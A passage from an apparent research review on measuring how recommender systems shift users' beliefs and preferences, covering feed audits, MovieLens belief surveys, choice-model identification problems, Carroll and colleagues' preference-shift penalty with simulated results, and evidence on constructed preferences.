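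Huleihel and Refael define a user's belief at time t as a probability distribution over states of the world, given the feeds she has seen so far. Her action is whichever option has the highest expected value under that belief. They measure how far beliefs and actions differ between the platform's feed and the reference feed, averaging over users and dates, and state that

V_action ≤ V_belief ≤ V_filter

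if the distance obeys the data-processing inequality. A small difference between feeds would thus limit the difference in beliefs and actions. A large difference between feeds implies nothing about beliefs. If Ruth has already read the council's decision to close the library, a feed full of rumours about it may not move her at all.

The ordering compares the two kinds of feed after the same history. But Ruth would have different histories under two policies, and small differences at each step can accumulate. Suppose one policy draws items with a mean slant of 0 and the other with a mean of 0.1, again with variance 1. The total variation between the two distributions is 0.04 for a single item but 0.89 for the average of 1,000 independent items. A reader whose opinion follows that average would end up with clearly different beliefs under the two policies.

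Huleihel and Refael average over users, whereas Cen and Shah guard against the worst case, the most gullible user. Huleihel and Refael object that the worst-case approach stops everyone from gradually changing their opinions, because a slight change in the most gullible user would count as a violation. This seems mistaken, since the audit compares two feeds rather than two dates, so an opinion that changes in the same way under both feeds causes no violation. Their objection that the most gullible user may be unrealistically gullible is more convincing. They acknowledge that averaging also has a weakness, since a platform could target only the few voters most likely to tip an election and leave everyone else with the reference feed.

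The proof that the procedure detects violations also appears to have a gap. Suppose Ruth's feed differs from her reference feed only after political stories, Omar's differs from his only after sport, and each difference is 0.8. V_filter is then 0.8. But the procedure tests one kind of item at a time across all users, so it measures an average difference of only 0.4 after either kind. If ε₂ is 0.6, the procedure may pass a platform that it should flag.

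The method needs a lot of data, because every kind of item has to appear often enough for the auditor to see what follows it. If crime stories make up 1% of a feed with ten items per slate, collecting 200 of them takes about 2,000 slates. Individual news stories rarely recur that often, so the auditor would have to group them into topics. Cen and Shah ran no experiments on their audit, and Huleihel and Refael leave testing theirs on real social media content to future work.

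### Asking before and after a recommendation

In their MovieLens experiment, Aridor and colleagues measured beliefs by asking users for them, and separated the effect of a recommendation from that of merely bringing a film to mind. *The Value of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. The researchers planned to invite active users who had rated more than 100 but fewer than 3,000 films, and hoped that 1,100 would take part and complete 20 surveys each on average. They sorted each user's 750 films by predicted rating and randomly assigned one film from each successive trio to each of three groups (open to recommendation, survey-only and control), so the groups had closely matched predicted ratings for that user.

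The site surveyed a user when she logged in, at most once a day. She first reported any films she had watched, and the site then asked her about ten films. For each one she hadn't seen, she looked at the poster, predicted her rating, and said on a five-point scale how certain she was. The survey did not show the site's own prediction. She then went to the home page, where eight recommended films appeared at the top and she could see a film's predicted rating by hovering over its title. Later surveys repeated some films from the previous one, so the researchers had answers from before and after a recommendation.

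Suppose Ruth expects to give a film 3 stars and the site predicts 4.5. After the recommendation, she expects to give it 3.8, so the gap between her expectation and the site's prediction shrinks by 0.8 stars, from 1.5 to 0.7. Over the same period, her expectation for a similar survey-only film rises from 3 to 3.1, and the gap shrinks by 0.1, from 1.5 to 1.4. The estimated effect of the recommendation is the difference between these two changes, 0.7 stars. Subtracting removes the effect of anything that would have changed both expectations equally, such as a second chance to think about the question.

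In the 2022 results from Aridor and colleagues, recommendations moved users' expectations of a film towards the site's predictions and made users who had been unsure about it more certain of what to expect. Recommendations also led users to look for more information. They opened the details page for 1.2% of the films in the control group and about 5.7% of the recommended ones, while including a film in a survey made no difference. Beliefs changed more among users who had opened the page, but recommendations still had an effect after the analysis accounted for these visits.

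Higher expected ratings and greater certainty were associated with a higher chance of watching. These beliefs weren't randomly assigned, so the association alone doesn't prove that they caused the viewing. In the latest version, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) conclude that beliefs drove viewing particularly among less experienced consumers.

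The survey probably missed some of the largest changes in belief. If a recommendation convinces a user so thoroughly that she watches the film that evening, she no longer has an expectation to report. Aridor and colleagues therefore call their test conservative.

Survey questions can also change what they are meant to measure. Users watched survey-only films slightly more often than control films, so the questions probably prompted some viewing. Comparing recommended films with survey-only films removes this effect if it is the same in both groups. It may differ, since Ruth could be more likely to notice a film among today's recommendations if she was asked about it yesterday. Asking about some films only once, after the recommendation, would avoid the effect of an earlier question. Comparing those answers with answers about randomly chosen survey-only films would still give an average effect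 of recommendation.

Reported beliefs may also differ from real ones. A user who has just seen a predicted rating of 4.5 might report a number close to it. An earlier experiment found this effect when people rated films they had already watched. The research plan reasonably treats a fall in uncertainty as a sign of genuine learning, but a user who remembers the site's number might also report it with more confidence.

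### Learning about a film or acquiring a taste

Ruth's expected enjoyment depends on both what she thinks a film is like and what she likes, so a change in her survey answer doesn't show whether her beliefs or her tastes changed. Suppose she gives comedy a weight of 1 and suspense a weight of 3, and believes a film is half comedy and half suspense. She expects to rate it 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. After a recommendation, she expects to rate it 2.5. She may have learned that the film is three-quarters suspense (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5), or her weight for suspense may have risen to 4 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5).

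Asking Ruth to rate a film she already knows would help show whether she has learned about the new film or developed a stronger taste for suspense. If she has seen a pure thriller and remembers it well, learning about the new film gives her no reason to change her rating of the thriller from 3. A stronger taste for suspense would raise that rating to 4.

In the model used by Aridor and colleagues, users also learn how much they enjoy films with certain features. Ruth may enjoy one thriller and then expect more from other thrillers. To look for such effects, the researchers used content tags to measure how similar films were. They found evidence that watching a film gave users information about similar films, but found no such effect from a recommendation alone. The recommendations therefore seem to have informed users mainly about the recommended films themselves.

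This doesn't rule out a change of taste. Watching a thriller may have shown Ruth that she already liked suspense, or it may have led her to like it. Either would raise her expectations of other thrillers. Her true tastes are fixed in the model, so any such rise counts as discovery.

### When an audit and a survey disagree

An audit can flag two feeds that leave everyone's beliefs the same. Suppose one feed has far more stories about the library than the other, but every reader has already seen the council's announcement. The audit correctly reports that the feeds could have affected decisions, but only a survey can show whether they did.

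An audit can also find no difference between two policies that affect beliefs differently. An audit of slant with 50 items will usually miss a true difference of 0.1, but a survey of thousands of randomly assigned readers may detect its effect on opinion. The audit also does not measure presentation unless the model of content includes it. If both policies show the same stories but one gives the closure rumour a larger headline, more people may believe the rumour under that policy.

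Surveys cover less than audits because people can answer only so many questions. The MovieLens surveys measured only beliefs about films, and a survey about the library would not detect a change in Ruth's beliefs about crime. If an audit's model of the content is right and the audit detects no difference between two feeds, that result gives some evidence about every decision that depends on them. An auditor could therefore compare the feeds first, find the topics on which they differ most, and survey a random sample of readers about those topics.

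## Inferring a change of preference from a change of action

In May, Ruth opened stories about politics and sport equally often. By November, two of every three stories she opened were about politics. The log records this change in her behaviour exactly, but it does not record her preferences. To conclude that the app has changed her preferences, an analyst needs a choice model, an assumed rule linking her preferences and the slate she is shown to the probability of each choice.

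### The same clicks from different preferences

A widely used choice model is the logit model. In the version that Carroll and colleagues use, the probability that Ruth picks topic x from a slate s is

P(x | s, u) = s(x) e^{βu(x)} / Σ_y s(y) e^{βu(y)}

Here s(x) is the share of the slate that topic x takes up, u(x) is the value Ruth places on it, and β measures how closely her choices follow those values. If β is zero, she picks at random from the slate. If β is very large, she almost always picks what she values most. With only politics and sport on offer, the odds that she picks politics are

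[ s(politics) / s(sport) ] × e^{β(u(politics) − u(sport))}

Let β be 1. If Ruth values politics ln 2 (about 0.69) above sport and sees an even slate, her odds of picking politics are 1 × 2, so she picks it two times in three. If she is indifferent between the topics but two-thirds of the slate is politics, the odds are 2 × 1, and she again picks politics two times in three. If her rate of picking politics rises from one half to two-thirds, the cause could therefore be a change in her preferences or a change in the slate.

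An analyst who has the slates can tell these two cases apart by dividing out the slate's share, or by showing Ruth an even slate and seeing what she picks. However, the log records which stories the app displayed, not which ones she noticed. If an even slate has politics at the top and Ruth rarely scrolls to the bottom, the slate she considers may be two-thirds politics.

Even if Ruth reads every headline, a change in her choices is still ambiguous, because the formula contains β and the difference in value only as a product. Suppose she values politics 0.35 above sport and picks it from an even slate 59% of the time. That share would rise to 67% if her preference strengthened and the difference doubled, but also if her preference stayed the same and β doubled, for example because she had started to read the headlines more carefully.

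### Slates that already depend on preferences

Recommenders choose slates to suit their users. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) shows that preference estimates made from many users at once can be biased when the options people see depend on what they like.

For example, suppose an app has 1,000 readers who pick politics over sport 80% of the time and 1,000 who pick it 20% of the time. If everyone chose once, politics would get half the choices. But the app offers the choice to 900 readers from the first group and only 100 from the second, so the log has 720 + 20 = 740 choices of politics out of 1,000. An analyst who ignores how the app selected these readers will conclude that readers in general prefer politics. If the app later offers the choice to everyone, the share will fall from 74% to 50%, as if readers had become less interested in politics, although nobody's preferences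 have changed.

One remedy is to weight each choice by the inverse of the probability that the reader who made it would see that slate. The 720 choices then count as 720 / 0.9 = 800 and the 20 choices as 20 / 0.1 = 200, for a total of 1,000 out of 2,000, or half. This works only if the analyst knows enough about each reader to estimate those probabilities, and it fails if the app never offers the choice to some kinds of reader.

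The recommender also has to infer preferences from behaviour, and its mistakes affect the next slate. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) models a well-meaning recommender that receives a noisy signal of each user's type. If 10% of users prefer opera, 90% prefer pop and the signal is pure noise, the best it can do is recommend pop to everyone. Opera never gets more than 10% of recommendations when the noise affects both groups alike, but it can get anything from none to 20% when it doesn't. If a platform's signals became noisier for both groups alike, opera lovers would see more pop and probably click on more of it, so their tastes would appear to be converging with everyone else's even if they hadn't changed.

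### Revealed and stated preferences

A revealed preference is inferred from what someone chooses, and a stated preference is one she reports when asked. The two often differ. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* compares them for 698 users of news recommenders. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their listed interests. But the average overlap between the listed and clicked categories (the number on both lists divided by the number on at least one) was only 0.23.

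A low overlap between the interests readers list and the categories they click on doesn't show that most readers misreport their interests. If a reader lists sport and science, and over several months clicks on those two and six other categories, the overlap is 2/8 = 0.25, even though they have read about everything they listed. The profiles also don't record when people changed their stated interests, so the comparison cannot show whether anyone's preferences shifted.

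When the two kinds of evidence conflict, it isn't obvious which to believe. Ruth may list science because she would like to be someone who reads it, and click on crime because the headlines are alarming. CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022) reports on an article by Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, which concludes that we cannot learn what people want, or what is best for them, by watching their choices.

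### Habit

Ruth may open the football report today partly because she opened it yesterday. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), which uses data from Netflix, explains why this effect is hard to identify. People tend to repeat their choices, either because the earlier choice affects the later one or because they had a taste for it all along.

Suppose readers who opened the football report yesterday have a 68% chance of opening it today, and the others have a 32% chance. This could be habit, with every reader alike and each day's choice affecting the next. It could also be that half the readers are fans who open the report on 80% of days and the other half open it on 20%, whatever they did the day before. Readers who opened it yesterday are then more likely to be fans, which produces the same two percentages.

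If the app puts football at the top for a day, it will raise football reading on later days if yesterday's choice affects today's, but not if readers only differ in taste. A longer record can help distinguish the two cases. Among readers who opened the report two days running, 76% would open it on the third day if they differ in taste, compared with 68% if only yesterday's choice matters. But a habit that builds up over several days could also produce the higher figure. Randomly changing what readers see on one day and following them afterwards gives better evidence.

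Even a lasting change in behaviour need not reflect a lasting change in the person. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed what users did, and the recommender learned from the new behaviour and changed the mix of categories in their feeds. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. Much of the evidence points to the change in the recommender as the cause, though someone who looked only at behaviour might have concluded that the campaign had persuaded users or given them a new habit.

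### Impulse

People also make impulsive choices that they would rather not make. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this by dividing a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. They compare the user to a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps while hoping the host won't refill it.

In their model, Ruth watches one video after another. With probability p, a video appeals to her impulsive self, and she moves on to the next without thinking. Otherwise her reflective self decides whether to stay. After each video there is a probability q that she still wants more. While she does, videos are worth v̄ to her on average, and once she has had enough they are worth nothing. Throughout, each video costs her W, the value of what she could be doing instead. If she opens the app at all, the expected number of videos in a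 session is

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected net value to her reflective self is

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the time until she has had enough, and the second covers the time she keeps watching after that. The table shows three feeds with v̄ = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Videos per session | Net value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
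| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Videos that hold her interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Videos that are harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Both changes double the session length, but one doubles the value Ruth gets from the session and the other reduces it to zero. Session length alone doesn't show which change the platform made. If p rose any further, opening the app would leave her worse off, so she would stop using it, and the average session would drop from 10 videos to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only p varies, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero net value.

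Impulse isn't always bad for the user in this model, because videos that are hard to stop watching may also be better. If v̄ were 2 + 0.8p, raising p from 0 to 0.5 would lengthen the session from 5 to 6 videos and raise its value from 5 to 6. But raising p further, to about 0.9, would lengthen the session to nearly 14 videos and reduce its value to zero.

Ruth's underlying preferences are the same in every row of the table, so behaviour can change a lot without any change in preferences. This description depends on treating the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, which Kleinberg and colleagues openly choose to do. Someone who also counted the pull of the next video as a preference would describe the same session differently.

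### Clicking to train the feed

Users may also choose what to click with future recommendations in mind. Suppose a user values watching a cat video now at 1. She believes that if she watches it, her next ten videos will be about cats and worth 0.2 each, and that if she skips it, they will be varied and worth 0.4 each. Watching is worth 1 + 2 = 3 in total and skipping is worth 4, so she skips a video she would have enjoyed. An analyst who assumes that she clicks only on the basis of how much she likes each video will conclude that she doesn't like cat videos.

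In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people behave this way. They built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657 of them. Everyone had two five-minute listening sessions with songs drawn at random from the same pool, so only the instructions differed. Half the participants expected personalised recommendations at the end, while the others believed the researchers were studying the musical tastes of people in general. Before the second session, the researchers also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and gave the rest no such information.

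Participants who thought that likes and dislikes mattered most rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought that listening time did. Those who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and listened to each song for less time. They seem to have sampled songs quickly to give the algorithm more information.

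One objection is that telling people an algorithm tracks their likes is close to asking them to use the like button. Cen and colleagues reply that participants who expected recommendations also made more use of the player's other controls, which no instructions had mentioned. Participants in the listening-time group also rated fewer songs than those who received no information, although their instructions didn't mention ratings.

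If the strategic explanation is right, information about the algorithm should matter most to people who expect recommendations from it. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this in their experiment, which they call surprising. They suggest that some participants may have brought the habit of planning ahead from other platforms. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported planning ahead in ordinary use, some by browsing in private mode or keeping separate accounts for different moods.

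When users behave strategically, data collected under one policy can mislead about how they would behave under another. If a platform announced that it would stop using likes, the number of likes might fall even though slates and tastes stayed the same. Users may also try to change what other people are recommended. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses a model in which users distort their ratings for this purpose, so a high rating partly expresses what a user thinks others should see.

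### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

More data would help with several of these problems. An analyst could vary the slates, follow people for longer or hide what the algorithm tracks. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that one ambiguity would remain even if the analyst knew what a person would do in every possible situation.

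Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes, so it has the same role as a choice model. An analyst who knows the behaviour π has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π. Their first theorem states that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner satisfies this equation, because one can always define a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

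Suppose Ruth always opens the crime story when her slate offers crime and gardening. She may prefer crime and choose what she prefers, prefer gardening and always choose what she likes least, or have no preference and open crime stories automatically. Each of these explanations predicts every click correctly.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Once a program describes Ruth's behaviour, it needs very little extra code to add that she values whatever she does and always does what she values. A realistic account of her tastes and biases needs a longer program. Reversing the sign of both her preferences and her planner adds almost no length, so simplicity also gives little reason to reject the account in which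 she hates crime stories and always picks what she hates. The argument is partly informal, because it relies on a "reasonable" programming language, which has no agreed definition.

Few people would believe that account of Ruth, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reason for rejecting it comes from assumptions about what people are like, not from her behaviour. Asking Ruth doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also an action, and using it requires assuming that she answers sincerely.

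The result applies to claims about preference shifts. If Ruth picked sport in May and politics in November from the same slate, an analyst could infer that her preferences changed by holding the planner fixed, or that she became more impulsive or more strategic by holding her preferences fixed. The size of a preference shift therefore always depends on the assumed choice model.

### Estimating preference shifts from logs

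The method Carroll and colleagues published in 2022 aims to predict, before a platform launches a new policy, how that policy would change users' preferences. It assumes a choice model and learns the rest from logs.

At time t, Ruth has an internal state z_t. It includes her preferences u_t and everything else that affects how they will develop, such as what she expects future slates to contain. Her next state depends on the current one and on the slate, according to the probabilities P(z_{t+1} | z_t, s_t). These are the dynamics of her preferences, and the analyst knows neither the dynamics nor the state. The analyst has only slates and choices, and proceeds as follows:

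1. Fix a choice model, such as the logit formula.
2. Train a neural network that takes the slates and choices so far and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences.
3. Combine that distribution with the next slate, using the choice model, to predict the next choice. Adjust the network to give higher probability to the choices that users actually made.
4. To simulate a new policy, feed the network a user's history, let the new policy pick a slate, and draw a choice from the predicted probabilities. Add both to the history and repeat. Averaging many such runs gives the expected preferences at each future date.

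Suppose the network assigns probability ½ to Ruth being indifferent between politics and sport, and ½ to her valuing politics ln 2 above sport. It then predicts that she will pick politics from an even slate with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ⅔, or about 58%. If readers with histories like hers pick politics more often than that, training will move the network towards the second possibility. Because the network never receives anyone's true preferences, it learns the preferences that would make the recorded choices likely under the assumed choice model.

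To decide which predicted shifts deserve attention, Carroll and colleagues name some "safe" shifts and flag policies whose effects differ greatly from them, rather than trying to define a bad shift. Besides the user's initial preferences, they use what they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes that would occur if a user could see and take in all the available content, unfiltered by a recommender. Nobody can collect such data, so they substitute the changes that would occur under a recommender that shows random slates. What counts as natural then depends on the pool of items, as with any random baseline.

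The distance defined earlier measures how far a policy's effects are from a safe shift. It is the extra value that the chosen items have for the user because her preferences differ from the safe ones.

To train a recommender that avoids unsafe shifts, one can subtract from its engagement a multiple of its distance from the initial preferences u_0 and a multiple of its distance from the natural preferences u_t^rnd. After rescaling, this amounts to maximising

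Σ_t E[ x_tᵀu_t^π + ν₁ x_tᵀu_0 + ν₂ x_tᵀu_t^rnd ]

where ν₁ and ν₂ are weights that the designer chooses. The first term is engagement, meaning the value of the chosen items to the user as she is now. The other two are the value of the same items to the person she was at the start and to the person she would have become under random slates. In the experiments all three terms have equal weight, which is the same as subtracting a third of each distance from engagement.

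### The simulated test

Testing such a method requires knowing people's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues used simulated users. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the opposite direction. Users start near 130° and gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. They expect future slates to resemble whatever is most common in the current one. Their choices follow their preferences most closely near 270°, where β is 4, and less closely near 80°, where it is 1. A user at 270° is more likely to pick the items that suit her, so a recommender gets more engagement by moving users there. Users shown random slates tend to drift towards 80°.

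The researchers generated 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each under a mixture of policies, and used 7,500 to train the network and 2,500 to check it. They then trained four recommenders, this time with direct access to the simulated users' true dynamics. Two maximised only the immediate reward, and two used reinforcement learning to maximise the long-term total. One of each kind had the penalty. The table shows the results, averaged over 1,000 trajectories.

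| Value of the chosen items under | Immediate reward, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Immediate reward, with penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Their natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

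The long-term recommender without the penalty had the highest engagement of the four, but it also moved users furthest, concentrating their preferences in one small region. Engagement didn't reveal this because it compares each item with the user's preferences at that moment. A user who starts at 130° would give an item at 270° a value of cos 140°, or −0.77. Once the recommender has moved her to 270°, she gives the same item a value of 1, and the engagement figure includes only the 1. The second and third rows show that the items that scored 7.49 with the changed users would have scored about zero with the same users at the start.

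The penalty reduced long-term engagement by about 30% and raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. The penalised recommender was trained to maximise this sum, so the increase shows that training worked but is only weak evidence that users are better off. The users' preferences also stayed visibly closer to their initial and natural ones, which is more informative.

Oddly, the formula can also give a negative distance. For the penalised long-term recommender, the distance from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, which means that users picked items that would have suited their initial preferences better than their current ones. The objective rewards this.

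A real platform wouldn't know the true dynamics, so the researchers repeated the test with recommenders trained only on the learned model of users. When evaluated on the true simulated users, the long-term recommender without the penalty scored 6.40 for engagement and 3.36 for the sum, while the penalised one scored 5.48 and 15.52. The method therefore still produced a policy that shifted preferences much less.

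The learned model worked less well as a warning system. It estimated the first recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true value, and the value of that recommender's items under natural preferences at 1.48, when the true figure was −1.83. It estimated the penalised recommender's sum at 15.15, close to the true 15.52. The model ranked the two policies correctly but greatly underestimated the problem with the worse one. One likely reason is that an aggressive policy leads users into situations that were rare in the training data.

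### What the method takes for granted

Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would gain from changing its users' preferences. The results show that the method can detect such a shift, but not how much real recommenders shift preferences. Real preferences also change for more complicated reasons, including changes in what people believe about the world, and learning those dynamics might take much more, and more varied, data. The simulated users also had to pick something from every slate, while real users can leave.

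The choice model is the most important assumption. When the researchers gave the network a moderately wrong β, its estimates were still nearly as good as those from exact calculation with the true dynamics, but larger errors made the results worse. They also found that a wrong choice model tended to predict choices less accurately, which could alert an analyst to the mistake. But this check can't detect an error that leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that several distributions of preferences can imply exactly the same choices, and report that this caused no trouble in their simulation, where the mathematical form they had chosen for preferences suited the simulated users. An analyst can't be sure that the chosen form will suit real users.

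They mention that one could instead predict behaviour and define the distances on it directly. This would remove the need for a choice model, but the distances would no longer measure changes in preference. They also concede that what they call a preference is only whatever explains a choice at one moment, and that people may have no fixed preferences to infer. Like the influence budget, the penalty doesn't distinguish a change that Ruth wants in herself from one she would resent.

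*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) distinguishes models of preference change that researchers specify in advance from models learned from data, and places the 2022 method in the second group. The paper analyses a model from the first group mathematically, without data from real users. In this model, the recommender assumes that users' preferences are fixed, but its recommendations shift those preferences towards the recommended items. Under some conditions, the recommender still ends up with accurate estimates of what users prefer. A platform could therefore predict its users well partly because it has changed them.

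The Netflix study and the field experiment with the temporary campaign use real behaviour, but neither tests the method of Carroll and colleagues. One could test it by training the network on old logs, predicting what users would choose under a new policy, and then randomly assigning some users to that policy. Accurate predictions would support the model of behaviour, but two analysts with different choice models could make the same predictions and still disagree about how far users' preferences had moved.

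## Whether preferences exist before the recommendation

Two analysts who disagree about how much Ruth's preferences have changed still assume that she had some to begin with. Suppose her news app starts offering podcasts and asks whether she prefers long ones or short ones. She has never listened to a podcast, but she answers "short". She may be reporting a taste she already had, or she may have formed one because the app asked. If she had no preference until then, it is unclear what starting point a later change should be measured from.

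### Where preferences come from

In *Rational Individual Behaviour in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott proposed that people have stable preferences but need experience to discover them. Someone new to a kind of choice may act impulsively and inconsistently, but with practice and feedback, her choices settle on what she preferred all along. On this account, Ruth's first answer about podcasts is a poor measure of a preference she already has, and she would give a more accurate one after hearing twenty of them. An app that played her those twenty would help her discover her taste without changing it.

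The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence against this view in experiments with gambles, published in 1971. Many people chose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, but when asked to price each gamble, they often put a higher price on the unlikely large win. No single ranking produces both answers. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often build a preference while answering, and that the form of the question affects what they build. For example, a question about price may draw attention to the size of the prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic later edited a book of research on the subject under the same title (2006).

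In *How Actions Create – Not Just Reveal – Preferences* (2008), Dan Ariely and Michael Norton describe how people infer what they like from their past actions, even actions they took for some accidental reason. A choice can therefore keep affecting preferences after it is made. Suppose Ruth opens a cycling story because the app put it at the top. A month later she remembers reading about cycling, concludes that she must be interested in it, and looks for more.

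People may also partly choose their preferences. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) models people who adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. They evaluate the future partly by their present worldview and partly by the one they expect to hold. If Ruth expects her app to be full of football for years, she might decide to start caring about football. The app would then have influenced her preferences through her own decision.

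These accounts differ on what happens when a recommender misinforms someone. If Ruth has a stable taste and has just watched a programme, a false prediction of how much she would like it should make little difference to her opinion. If she forms her opinion when asked for it, the prediction may influence it.

### What a displayed rating does to an opinion

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked people to rate films they had seen while showing them a predicted rating for each. People's ratings moved towards the prediction whether or not it was accurate. However, people rated fairly consistently across different rating scales, which suggests that their answers also drew on something stable. They could also tell when a system was manipulating its predictions.

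The prediction appeared after people had watched the film, so it cannot have changed how much they enjoyed it. But someone who only half remembers a film may reasonably treat the displayed number as evidence of how much she liked it.

In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) report three laboratory experiments. In two of them, people rated television programmes immediately after watching, which reduced the role of memory. Their ratings still moved towards the recommender's prediction. The shift was proportional to how far the researchers had altered the prediction, and it depended on how reliable the recommender seemed.

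A later review by the same team, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), reports that ratings shift by an average of about 0.35 stars for each star added to or subtracted from the prediction. If Ruth would rate a programme 3.2 after seeing a prediction of 3, she would rate it about 3.55 after seeing a prediction of 4. The team found this effect for films, television programmes, songs and jokes. Showing the average rating from other users had about as much effect as showing a personal prediction, and showing both had no more effect than showing one.

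To test whether predictions do more than lead people to type a similar number, the team let people buy songs at a price they named themselves. Adding a star to the prediction raised the price people would pay by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first. People could not have copied the number, because the prediction was in stars and the price in cents, though the effect is stronger when both use the same scale. The team also tried seven ways of displaying predictions. Graphical displays had less effect than numbers, but none removed the effect entirely.

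These results do not show that every recommendation has such an effect. When the researchers gave people a list of top recommendations without predicted ratings, they found no discernible effect on later ratings. The effect seems to come from the displayed rating, which a news feed like Ruth's doesn't have. The review also notes that few researchers have checked whether the effect lasts a day or a month. If it vanishes by the next morning, the displayed rating has changed the person's answer but has hardly changed the person in a lasting way.

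The team has described the effect in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In 2013 they called the displayed rating an anchor for the viewer's "constructed preference". The review calls the effect "preference pollution", meaning that the recommendation has altered a rating that should depend only on the person's experience of the item. The second term implies that the person already had a preference for the recommendation to alter. If people construct their preferences as they answer, they also construct the ratings they give without a displayed prediction, only under different conditions. Those ratings can still serve as a baseline, but there is no special reason to treat them as people's true preferences.

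### A music recommender that is usually wrong

The pull might come from reasonable trust in the recommender. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025) studied this with thirty people and songs that each had already rated as liked or disliked. Before each ten-second excerpt, a recommender gave a cue predicting whether the listener would like it. The study used three recommenders, with accuracies of 80%, 50% and 20%, and didn't tell listeners which was which. Listeners rated each excerpt from 1 to 9, and after every tenth one they rated how much they trusted the recommender. They trusted the more accurate recommenders more, already in the first ten trials.

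Songs that people had liked before still got higher ratings than songs they had disliked, so the cues did not replace earlier tastes. But ratings were also higher after a "like" cue than after a "dislike" cue, by 0.78 points for liked songs and 0.55 points for disliked songs. Every excerpt had a cue, so the experiment cannot show how much of each gap comes from encouragement and how much from discouragement.

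The evidence that trust strengthened the cues' effect is weak. In the main analysis, Cheung and colleagues found no sign that a recommender's accuracy changed the effect of its cues. When they adjusted each song's rating by the rating it had received under the 50% recommender, a "dislike" cue from the 80% recommender lowered ratings by 0.26 points more than one from the 20% recommender. They found no such difference for "like" cues.

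Listeners could learn to expect the opposite of what the 20% recommender predicted. A model of how they learned from their own ratings suggests that they came to expect more enjoyment after its "dislike" cues than after its "like" cues. If listeners had treated the cues only as information, this recommender's cues should have had the reverse effect on ratings, but the main analysis detected no reversal. The cues may therefore have affected ratings in a way that did not depend on listeners believing them, although a study of thirty people could miss a modest difference between recommenders.

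### People who predict their own ratings

If people formed preferences only when asked, and only from whatever was in front of them, a guess made before watching a film would be a poor predictor of a rating given weeks later. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested such guesses on MovieLens. From March 2023 to May 2024, members saw homepage prompts to guess how they would rate particular films they said they had not seen. They ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts but still made 26,020 guesses. Of these, 551 guesses from 277 members preceded a rating by at least a day, with a median gap of 58 days.

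The researchers compared the guesses with MovieLens's own predictions and with three recommenders they trained themselves. One used matrix factorisation, another predicted a rating from the member's ratings of similar films, and the third combined all the machine forecasts with facts about the film and the member. They also measured how often each forecast correctly ordered two films that the same member later rated differently.

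| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined forecast | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens's prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

The members beat every machine on correlation and error. They also clearly beat MovieLens at ordering films, but their lead over the three trained recommenders at that task was small enough to be due to chance. Adding a member's guess about a film to all the machines' information reduced the squared error by 26%. Her earlier guesses about other films could not replace this one, so she seems to have known something about how well that particular film would suit her.

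These results fit Plott's account well. Chen and colleagues write member i's rating of film m as

y_im = q_m + μ_i + τ_im + ε_im

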